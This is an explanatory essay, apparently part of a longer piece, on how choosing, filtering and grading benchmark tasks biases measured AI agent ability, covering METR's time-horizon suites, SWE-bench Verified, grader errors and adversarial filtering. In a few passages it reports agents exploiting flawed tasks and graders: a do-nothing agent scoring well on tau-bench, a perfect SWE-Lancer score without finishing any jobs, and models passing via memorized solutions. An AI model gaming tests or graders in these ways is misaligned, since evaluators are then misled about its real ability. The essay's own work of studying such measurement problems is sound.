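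Writing the tasks blind prevents one selection effect, because authors who haven't seen any results can't favor questions that models get wrong. Removing the five questions that people failed is less neutral. Some may have been badly worded, but questions that several professionals got wrong are probably hard for models too. The effect is small. A model that answered all 66 remaining questions correctly, but would have missed all five removed ones, scores 100% instead of 93%. The blinding was also limited, because Claude wrote many of the SWAA questions, according to one of the paper's authors.

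### Weighting by family

Some HCAST families contain many variants of one idea, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword. An agent that can do one can often do the others, so counting them all equally would give that idea too much influence. Kwa and colleagues weight each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, which gives the family a total weight of n · 1/√n = √n. A family of nine crossword tasks therefore counts three times as much as a family with one task, instead of nine times.

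This adds diversity, but it doesn't make the suite representative. A family's weight still depends on how many variants somebody wrote, and some families, such as making crosswords, are rarely part of a software engineer's job. Removing the selection effect would require weighting each task in proportion to w(t)/π(t), its importance in the target work divided by its chance of entering the suite, so that tasks unlikely to get in would count for more. Nobody knows π(t) for the tasks in HCAST, and no weighting can account for work that had no chance of entering the suite.

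### Repairs and longer tasks

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15 old tasks, and changed the definition, the estimated human time or both for another 53. In all, it removed or revised 68 of the original 170 tasks (40%), generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors or an agent could easily exploit the task. A successful human trial evidently doesn't catch every flaw, since a tester who solves a task honestly may never notice a shortcut.

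The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used researchers' estimates for the rest. The reason is largely cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars.

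The new mix of tasks changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from 2023 fell by 57%, to 3.6 minutes. Because newer models rose and older ones fell, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but based on its comparisons, it attributes only a small part of the change to that. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but the two suites share many tasks, so the two estimates should differ by chance less than the interval implies.

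*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 assessment of abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one open-ended task, models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then judge. This task would have failed the 2025 requirement for a scoring program. Models did much worse on this kind of work than on coding.

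### Harvesting tasks from repositories

SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, started with existing work instead of proposals. It paired issues from 12 open-source Python projects with the code changes that fixed them, 2,294 pairs in all according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*. Epoch AI notes that the project's maintainers had to have accepted every fix. This gives some assurance of quality, but it leaves out issues that maintainers rejected, argued over or never addressed.

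The agent receives the project's code and the text of the issue, and hidden tests check its changes. Many of the original issues didn't work well under these conditions. Some descriptions were too vague for a reader to tell what the tests would require, some tests rejected correct fixes, and others could fail depending on the operating system or Python version.

To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had professional developers check whether the issues were clear and the tests fair (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 93 annotators. Three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and only 500 (29%) remained.

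This cut drops both issues whose tests reject correct fixes and issues that are vague. An issue with a faulty test may still be a good task, but dropping it removes a false failure. Maintainers often receive vague reports and have to work out what the user meant, so dropping those removes a real and probably harder part of the job. Both raise the score, but only the loss of vague issues moves it away from the agent's true success rate on maintenance work. Repairing the faulty tests would have kept more of the work in the suite.

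Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the problems left after this review were still flawed. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and it describes the remaining faults in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Concentrating on failures is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but it is likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because agents pass those. SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor, had similar faults. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that the 30% is a share of 731 public tasks, and that some of them have tests that enforce details missing from the instructions.

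### Selecting tasks from other benchmarks

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws 233 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks, including some that involve images or desktop software. Liu and colleagues first removed any task for which they couldn't define the required output files or a reliable scorer. This rule is looser than METR's in 2025, because the scorer can be a program, a language model with a rubric, or a combination. It also led to scoring errors, and Liu and colleagues cancelled 143 positive scores, some of them given to empty outputs, after checking suspicious grades against what the agents had done.

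Next, Liu and colleagues removed easy tasks. They ran a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, three times on each single-step task and dropped those it solved every time. If the model's chance of solving a task is q, the task is kept with probability 1 − q³. A task that the model solves half the time has an 87.5% chance of being kept, and one that it solves 90% of the time has a 27% chance. They filtered other tasks by difficulty only where the source benchmark labeled it, keeping those marked medium or hard.

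The three-trial rule seems to have left many fairly easy tasks in the suite. In the final evaluation, the same small model scored 85.8% on single-step text tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.2%. Chance is one likely reason, since even a task that the small model solves 86% of the time has a 36% chance of being kept after three trials. Partial credit and the move to a new agent environment may also have contributed.

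Finally, Liu and colleagues selected tasks by hand to cover the categories of each source benchmark without letting any one dominate. They call this a representativeness filter, but it makes the suite representative only of the 22 benchmarks. Every remaining task has passed through two sets of filters.

### What each filter removes

In this table, "up" means the stage tends to push the suite's success rate above the agent's success rate on the target work, and "down" means the reverse. These are the expected directions, and a particular suite may differ.

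| Stage | Reason for the filter | What is lost | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal: suitable form | Agents can work through text and commands | Persuasion, teamwork, graphical software | Up |
| Proposal: difficulty | Leaves room to measure progress | Short and routine jobs | Down |
| Proposal: novelty | Prevents success from memory | Work that resembles published solutions | Down; undetected leaks push up |
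| Written instructions | An outsider can start without asking questions | Insider context, vague requests, goals that emerge during the work | Up |
| Contained environment | Makes runs safe and repeatable | Live services, changing conditions, tasks that models refuse | Mostly up |
| Scoring program | Makes grading cheap and consistent | Work that needs taste or judgement | Up |
| Human trial | Shows that the task is possible | Solvable problems that no tester solved | Slightly up |
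| Timing by baseliners | Gives each task a length | Reliable lengths for tasks that are too long or costly to time | None on success rates; either way on horizons |
| Removal of faulty tasks | Makes passes and failures meaningful | Real work with unclear descriptions or poor tests | Up if unclear work goes; otherwise mainly a correction |
| Weighting by family | Stops near-duplicates from dominating | Influence of large families, even where that work is common | Either way |

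## Requiring that success can be checked

When a program has to grade every task, a suite can overstate an agent's ability in three ways. No automatic test can measure whether a software manual is helpful, so the suite builder may leave out the task of writing one (exclusion) or ask instead for a list of the software's commands in a fixed format, which a program can compare with the correct list (simplification). When an agent adds a feature to the software, the tests may check that the feature works but not whether the agent documented it (partial grading).

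These errors add up. Suppose an employer would accept an agent's work on 45% of the target work, on 60% of the tasks that enter the suite before they are simplified, and on 68% of them afterwards. If the agent passes the scoring program on 80% of the simplified tasks, its score is 35 points too high. Excluding tasks adds 15 points, simplifying them adds 8, and partial grading adds 12. A stricter grader would remove only the 12 points from partial grading.

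In a passage that Witkin quotes, Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that designing tasks for automatic scoring tends to make them less open-ended and less dependent on sensible value judgements. Measuring this effect would mean running agents on both the original task and the version adapted for automatic scoring, and the original usually takes a lot of work to grade. There is more evidence on exclusion and partial grading.

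### Why leaving out fuzzy tasks probably flatters AI

A fuzzy task is one that is hard to evaluate. Its goal may be unclear, as when a manager asks for a better strategy. Or the goal may be clear but hard to verify, as with code that should still be easy to maintain in five years.

One reason to expect agents to do worse on fuzzy tasks is that developers train them by reinforcement learning, which requires many scored attempts. A program can score code and mathematics, but scoring a research plan might take an expert an afternoon, or require waiting a year to see whether the plan worked.

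In 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers were training all major general-purpose models this way, with striking results where answers are easy to verify. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, the best models went from about 10% to about 25% within the year. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because benchmarks mostly cover checkable questions, and equally fast progress on work that is harder to check could easily have gone unrecorded.

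Agents can also use checks while they work. If each attempt at a task has a 30% chance of success and the agent can recognize a success, five independent attempts give it a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of submitting a correct answer. If it can't tell good attempts from bad ones and picks one at random, its chance is still 30%. An agent speeding up a training script can time each version and keep the fastest, but it gets no such signal when choosing a research direction.

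This advantage doesn't extend to every task that a program can grade, because some are harder for the agent to check than for the grader. SWE-bench Verified, for example, hides its tests, so the agent has to write its own or judge the code by reading it.

There is also evidence against a large gap. On GDPval, where experts rather than programs judge the work, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals on most tasks. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and found that this broadly matched the model's results on manually scored tasks. The GDPval result is stronger evidence, because METR was reporting a general impression rather than a measured comparison. It suggests that agents can do well on work that no program can grade, at least when the brief is clear and complete. If so, unclear goals and slow feedback are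 more likely to cause agents trouble than the lack of a scoring program.

### METR's tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 assessment included tasks without a quick, clear signal of success, such as designing AI evaluations for METR's own use. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on another of these tasks, scoring philosophical arguments.

Published accounts of the design task report two findings that are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, both say that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings could be true if METR was rating the general quality of a model's designs and no single design was worth adopting. Neither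 account explains what the bar was, and both draw on reporting by MIT Technology Review, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The safest reading is that the best model came close to METR's standard without producing anything METR wanted to use.

Even a clear failure on this task would be hard to interpret. Designing a useful evaluation is hard for people too, and neither account gives a score for people who attempted it, so models might fail because the goal is fuzzy or because the work is difficult. A failure on the philosophy task would be easier to interpret because that task includes a human comparison. But the nearest thing to an answer key for the strength of an argument is other people's ratings, so a model that was right where the raters were wrong would lose marks.

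The rate of progress is even less certain. Faisal concludes that AI is improving far more slowly on work where nobody can say for sure what a good result looks like. He reports that the length of checkable tasks that frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. But a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year is also substantial, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. Faisal also notes that the judgement tasks are few. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the assessment, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Kinniment and colleagues similarly describe the relevant capabilities in their title as "getting harder to measure".

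So the November results support the view that excluding these tasks makes AI look more capable than it is, but they don't show by how much. Estimating that would also require knowing how much of AI research consists of such tasks.

### What a passing grade leaves out

Partial grading is easier to study, because researchers can take work that has passed a program's tests and ask a person whether it is good enough. In open-source software, the natural standard is whether a project's maintainers would accept the work. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for revisions.

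In August 2025, METR published a small study of this kind. It used 18 issues from two large, mature projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis. The issues had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR considered only issues that the original developer had written tests for, and it started with the shortest. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and could not see the tests. METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

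The agent passed all the tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, looking for five kinds of fault, and found that none was ready to merge.

| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
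| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the core function were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Passing was therefore a poor indicator of the quality of the rest of the work, although the percentages are very rough because only four submissions passed.

The passing submissions were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one ready, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. For a company that can spare that time, the agent is more useful than a success rate of zero implies, but less useful than the test results imply.

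The issues in this study may have been easier than most. METR points out that an issue for which someone could write many tests was probably more clearly defined than average. But the two projects have high standards for documentation and style, and the same code might have been good enough for a start-up's internal tool.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a much larger study, in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR told them to apply their usual standards but ignore missing tests.

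The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Across the five models, about 56% of patches passed the tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate, adjusted for their strictness with human work, was 24 points lower, at roughly 32%. Maintainers would therefore have rejected nearly half of the patches that SWE-bench Verified counts as successes.

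This gap is smaller than in the 2025 study, where every passing submission fell short. Chance could explain some of the difference. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough, four in a row would fall short about 6% of the time. The 2025 study also used larger changes, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. Missing tests don't explain the difference, because all 15 submissions in the 2025 study had at least three kinds of fault and would have fallen short even if missing tests were not counted.

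The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for more serious reasons, such as breaking other code or not fixing the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Many patches instead went from failing the tests to passing them with bad code. This was progress in a sense, and it raised the benchmark score, but maintainers would still have rejected those patches.

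It is less clear whether the gap is widening. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, adjusted acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

METR doesn't present the results as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The 24 points are best read as the error, in 2025, of treating a SWE-bench score as the share of issues an agent could close without help.

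Correcting an error of this kind can shorten a time horizon considerably. By the formula given earlier, an agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 passes about 77% of half-hour tasks. If an employer would accept 65% of those passes, the agent satisfies the employer on half of the half-hour tasks, which makes its horizon 30 minutes. If the employer accepted only half of the passes at every task length, the agent would never reach 50% and would have no 50% horizon. Such a low acceptance rate is unlikely for very short tasks such as picking a file, where an answer is either right or wrong and there is no code quality to criticize.

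### Whether the bias grows with task length

Longer work is plausibly fuzzier. The instructions for a ten-minute job can specify nearly everything that matters, but in a month-long job the worker has to decide what to do first, what to drop and when the result is good enough. The result also takes longer to evaluate, and some of its effects only appear after people have used it for a while. If so, the long tasks in a benchmark suite would be unrepresentative of long work, since suites rarely include fuzzy tasks.

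To see what this would do to the score, let c(t) be the agent's success rate on checkable tasks of length t, z(t) its rate on fuzzy ones, and f(t) the fuzzy share of real work of that length. The true success rate is (1 − f)·c + f·z. If the suite contains only checkable tasks, it measures c, so it overstates the true rate by

f(t) · (c(t) − z(t)).

If agents always did 30 points worse on fuzzy tasks, and such tasks made up 10% of ten-minute jobs and 60% of month-long ones, a suite that left them out would overstate success rates by 3 points on the short jobs and 18 points on the long ones. It would exaggerate the time horizons of strong models more than those of weak ones, because strong models' horizons fall at lengths where fuzzy work is common. This would distort the trend, making progress look too fast.

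METR's judgement tasks, and its finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, provide some evidence that agents have more trouble with fuzzy work. The claim that longer tasks contain a larger share of fuzzy work is mostly conjecture, based on what long projects are like. Testing it would require a sample of real work of many lengths, with ratings of how hard each piece was to evaluate. The two studies of code review are consistent with the conjecture, because the agents did worse on the larger changes. But the studies differ in models, reviewers and standards, and METR warns that they are not strictly comparable.

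The conjecture also has exceptions. Translating a large program into another programming language can take people months, yet the tests for the old program can check much of the new one. Long tasks with checkable results may also require some of the skills that fuzzy work needs. An agent pursuing an ambitious research goal must set priorities and manage its resources, even if a program grades the final result. Such tasks would test some of the skills that benchmarks miss by excluding fuzzy work, although they are expensive to build and run.

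### When the grader makes mistakes

Scoring programs also make errors on the things they do check. They accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and rejecting right answers makes AI look worse than it is.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten popular agent benchmarks. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Seven benchmarks fell short on task validity and seven on outcome validity.

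Some of the errors were large. τ-bench, a test of customer service, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket. Its grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. On SWE-Lancer, the suite of Upwork jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

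KernelBench, which measures how well models write fast code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because it tested them on too narrow a range of inputs. For example, a function called ReLU returns zero for every negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a grader that tries only negative numbers can't distinguish it from a program that always returns zero.

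Benchmark errors can also understate performance. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which graders' assumptions about the format of answers lowered measured performance by 5.3%. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, text matching overstated performance by 5.2%, while limits on how often agents could contact the sites kept them from finishing some tasks.

The same faulty grader can flatter a weak agent and penalize a strong one. Let p be the agent's true success rate, a the chance that the grader accepts a failure, and r the chance that it rejects a success. The measured rate is

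m = p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·a,

so the error m − p is (1 − p)·a − p·r. If a and r are both 10%, an agent with a true rate of 20% scores 26%, while one with a true rate of 90% scores 82%. A real gain of 70 points looks like a gain of 56. Wrongly accepted work matters most while agents usually fail, and wrongly rejected work matters most once they usually succeed.

SWE-bench Verified seems to have reached the second stage before OpenAI dropped it. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that o3 often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

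In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For one issue in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name the description didn't give. Any agent that chose another name failed, even if its code worked. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't mention. One problem came from a patch that fixed three separate issues in SymPy, a mathematics library. The agent saw the description of only one, but the tests checked all three.

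About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%) are faulty. If an honest agent could solve none of them, it could score at most about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the maximum. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning showed that it knew from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. The tests rejected valid solutions and favored models that remembered the original one. OpenAI found signs of such memory in every frontier model it tested and recommended that developers stop reporting the benchmark. Epoch AI still publishes results for it but labels it "Flawed".

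METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. It also asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers judged patches that agents had written, many of which were wrong for other reasons. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be almost 20%. When METR adjusted its results for the errors it found, the gap between tests and maintainers stayed about the same.

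Partial grading therefore probably inflated the SWE-bench Verified scores of 2025 models more than faulty tests lowered them. This could change for stronger models that write cleaner code, because faulty tests would cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

### Human graders

The obvious remedy is to have people grade the work, since they can accept unanticipated solutions and they notice when code is unreadable. OpenAI praises GDPval for relying on trained reviewers who judge each result as a whole, an approach it calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

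As a rough estimate, suppose grading one run by hand takes an expert 5% of the time a person needs to do the task. Twenty grades then take as long as one human attempt, and at six runs per agent, METR would need that many for little more than three agents. Grading the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite would take at least 74 hours of expert time for every new agent, while a scoring program costs almost nothing to rerun.

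Suite builders can save some of this time by letting a program grade first. In the 2026 study, five models each attempted 95 issues, producing 475 patches. The maintainers reviewed the 265 that had passed the tests and a small sample of the others. Sampling the failures shows how often the program rejects good solutions. Clear failures also take less effort to grade than borderline cases, so the average grading time may be lower than 5%. It falls further if the grader has just done the same task at work.

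Human grades also contain errors. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that their projects had once merged. They agreed much more about how close a patch was to being ready, and rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% ready. When METR applied this looser standard to all patches, models still scored about half as well as the tests implied. The main result therefore doesn't depend on how strict maintainers were about final details.

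Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but it assumes that they never accept a bad one. Solving the grader formula for the true rate gives

p = (m − a) / (1 − a − r).

With m = 34%, r = 32% and a = 0, the true rate is 50%, as in METR's method. If maintainers also accept 10% of bad patches, the true rate drops to 41%. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches comes from only 47 patches, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A study that uses human graders to compare AI with humans therefore needs a good number of human submissions too.

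### Model graders with rubrics

A language model can also grade answers, usually with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. This is much cheaper than paying an expert and can cover qualities that are hard to test with a program, such as the clarity of documentation. The main work is writing the rubric and checking that the grades are right.

Zhu and colleagues note that language models grade more accurately in some fields than in others. They recommend running a pilot study before relying on one, to check how often it agrees with people and whether it gives the same work the same grade twice. They also recommend testing whether an agent can trick it. Liu and colleagues had to cancel positive scores on OmniStepBench, which illustrates why such checks matter.

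How often a model should be expected to agree with an expert depends on how often experts agree with one another. Suppose two maintainers each accept 68% of sound patches and their disagreements with past decisions are pure chance. They would give the same verdict on a sound patch only 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). A model that agreed with one of them 56% of the time would be as good as a second maintainer, but would fall far short of a 90% target. Comparing the model with the average verdict of several experts is better because the average is less noisy, but it multiplies the cost of the pilot.

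Overall agreement can also hide a bias. If experts reject 80% of a set of submissions, a useless grading model that rejects everything still agrees with them 80% of the time. The pilot should report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because these are the a and r that determine the error in the score. It should also use work from the strongest agents available, because a grader that catches an old model's crude mistakes may still accept a polished but wrong answer from a new one.

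Good model graders would change training as well as evaluation. In its 2025 study, METR noted that if they can give useful rewards for subjective work, the gap between test results and human review may not last. Agents could then practise on subjective tasks as they now practise on code, and leaving those tasks out of benchmarks would inflate their scores less. But if a developer trained an agent on the same grader that a suite uses, a higher score could mean that the agent's work had improved or only that it had learned what the grader rewards. Suite builders would have to keep their own graders out of training and continue to compare the graders' scores with human ones. Those comparisons take expert time, though far less than having people grade every run.

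## Choosing tasks that are interesting or hard enough

A program could easily check whether an agent had renamed 200 files correctly, but few benchmark suites include such a task. Nobody earns a bounty or a publication for proposing it, and once every model can do it, it no longer distinguishes between them. In practice, a "moderately interesting" task is one that somebody thought was worth writing up and that some models still fail.

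Builders sometimes apply the second condition to a finished suite. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 240 teamwork tasks, such as refusing a colleague's unsafe shortcut. Nearly every model passed 28 of the tasks, and almost none passed another 8. Wu and colleagues call these 36 tasks candidates for replacement, because they do little to show which model is better. A model that passes 60% of the 240 tasks, including all 28 easy ones and none of the 8 hard ones, would score 57% without those 36.

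Leaving out routine work can matter much more than this. Suppose a programmer's day consists of 12 routine jobs of 15 minutes each, such as updating a library, and 3 interesting ones of 100 minutes each. An agent completes 95% of the routine jobs and half of the interesting ones. It scores 50% on a suite of interesting jobs, but it completes 86% of the day's jobs. Weighted by hours, the figure is 67%, because the routine jobs are short.

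Dull work often comes in bulk, though, and it is hard to get through a large batch without a mistake. An agent that renames each file correctly 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting all 200 right. The agent is nearly perfect at this job if two wrong names don't matter, but it usually fails if a single wrong name breaks a program.

### Interesting tasks that suit AI

Choosing interesting tasks can also raise scores. People enjoy puzzles and programming contests, so they publish large numbers of problems with worked solutions, and models train on them. A contest problem also has to contain everything the contestant needs, while a dull job may depend on a badly scanned form or a filing system that only one office uses.

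A benchmark builder who leaves out tasks that people find trivial may leave out some that AI fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) points out that frontier models still make mistakes on such tasks, even though AI has reached gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest. One of its questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

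Some evidence suggests that familiarity matters more to models than difficulty does. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares models with five French speakers on quiz questions in French. On the six topics where models scored lowest, people did better. People's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores stayed close to random guessing at every level. The suggested explanation is that models had seen little text about these topics. Because the study chose the topics for the models' low scores, people were likely to do better on them. The models' flat scores across difficulty levels are more informative, although five people is a small sample.

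### Keeping only what models get wrong

The most direct way to make a suite hard is adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that current models get wrong. An early example is HellaSwag, a 2019 test of common sense. Each question describes the start of an event, and the model picks the most likely continuation from four options.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built *HellaSwag* to replace SWAG, an earlier test that gives the start of an event and four possible endings to choose from. People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models scored under 60%, but Google's BERT model soon reached over 86%. BERT still scored 74.8% when Zellers and colleagues showed it only the endings. It had mostly learned to recognize the style of the wrong endings, which a weak language model had written.

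HellaSwag used a stronger model to write many wrong endings. HellaSwag then split the questions at random into two parts, trained BERT on one part to tell real endings from generated ones, and replaced the wrong endings in the other part that BERT spotted easily. It repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. People then removed generated endings that sounded realistic. On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and the large version of BERT scored 47.3%, while guessing gives 25%.

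The filter used BERT, but it lowered other models' scores too. An older system that had scored 59% on SWAG scored only 33.3% on HellaSwag, and BERT still came first. This suggests that the filter found a weakness common to models of the time, though the result may not apply to later ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that the filter targeted models very different from current ones, and criticizes HellaSwag for containing nonsensical text. Some questions have no good ending, so a model earns the point just by avoiding the worst options.

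Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 models in turn. In one of the datasets, MNLI, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full dataset. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The models and the kind of task were the same in both cases, so neither score shows how good models are at the task unless we know how the questions were chosen.

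The filtered datasets also ranked models poorly. The order changed with the choice of filter model, partly because filtering had squeezed all the scores into a narrow range where a few answers could change a model's place. Scores fell the most for models built on the same base as the filter model. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of those are probably hard, and others may have no clear answer.

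### Regression to the mean

Part of the difficulty that adversarial filtering creates disappears when the same model tries again. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 tasks 70% of the time, and the builder runs it once and keeps the roughly 300 tasks it fails. Its score on those tasks is 0% on the first run but about 70% (210 tasks) on a second. The model failed those 300 by chance, since they were no harder than the 700 the builder discarded. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

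Real tasks do differ in difficulty, so the rebound is usually smaller. If p is the model's chance of solving a task, the task survives the filter with probability 1 − p. The expected score on a fresh run is then

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = m − Var(p) / (1 − m),

where m is the model's average success rate on the unfiltered tasks. When all tasks are equally hard, the variance is zero and the score returns all the way to m. Now suppose that half of the 1,000 tasks have a 95% chance of success and the other half 45%. The average is still 70%, and the model still fails about 300 tasks, but 275 of those come from the harder half. A fresh run gives 49%. If the model always solves 700 tasks and never solves the other 300, a fresh run gives 0%, and the filter has found real limits.

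In METR's results, described earlier, GPT-5 always solved roughly one third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance of solving each mixed task, it would score about 17% in its next run on a suite made from the tasks it failed in one run.

This distorts comparisons between generations of models. Some tasks stayed in the benchmark because the filter model failed them by chance, so its score at selection is too low. A new model with the same ability will still score above zero if its chance failures are independent of the filter model's, and this can look like progress. Builders can avoid most of the problem by never reporting the runs they used for selection, or by writing tasks blind, as METR did with SWAA.

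Averaging several attempts before deciding whether to keep a question also helps. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business judgement, had a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer each question five times while another model checked the answers against a list of facts. The builders kept a question only if the answers covered at most 60% of the list on average. If the five attempts are independent, averaging them cuts the random error by more than half. Because a small model did the filtering, the questions weren't selected using the failures of the stronger models under test.

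### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, applied adversarial filtering on a large scale. A question with an exact answer was eligible only if every model on the panel got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. The benchmark has 2,500 public questions, mostly at graduate level or on very specific topics. The builders offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

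*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed to answer about 13,000 of these, which then went to human reviewers. In the first evaluation, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 8.0%, and the paper acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design". It attributes scores above zero to noise, because models sometimes guess right on a second try, and warns against reading small changes near zero as progress.

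Later gains are far too large for that explanation. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 in early 2026. Models had learned to answer many questions that earlier models got wrong. But because the builders had already thrown out the questions that early models could answer, these gains don't show that models went from answering almost no graduate-level questions to answering half of them.

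Selecting questions a second time can change the scores again. *FUSE* (2026) studies methods for picking the best of 50 answers to the same question. No method can succeed if all 50 are wrong, so its 649-question version of the exam excludes questions where none of the 50 was correct. A single answer was right 52.1% of the time on this version. Excluding those questions makes sense for comparing the methods, but it raises the score, so the 52.1% isn't comparable with scores on the full exam.

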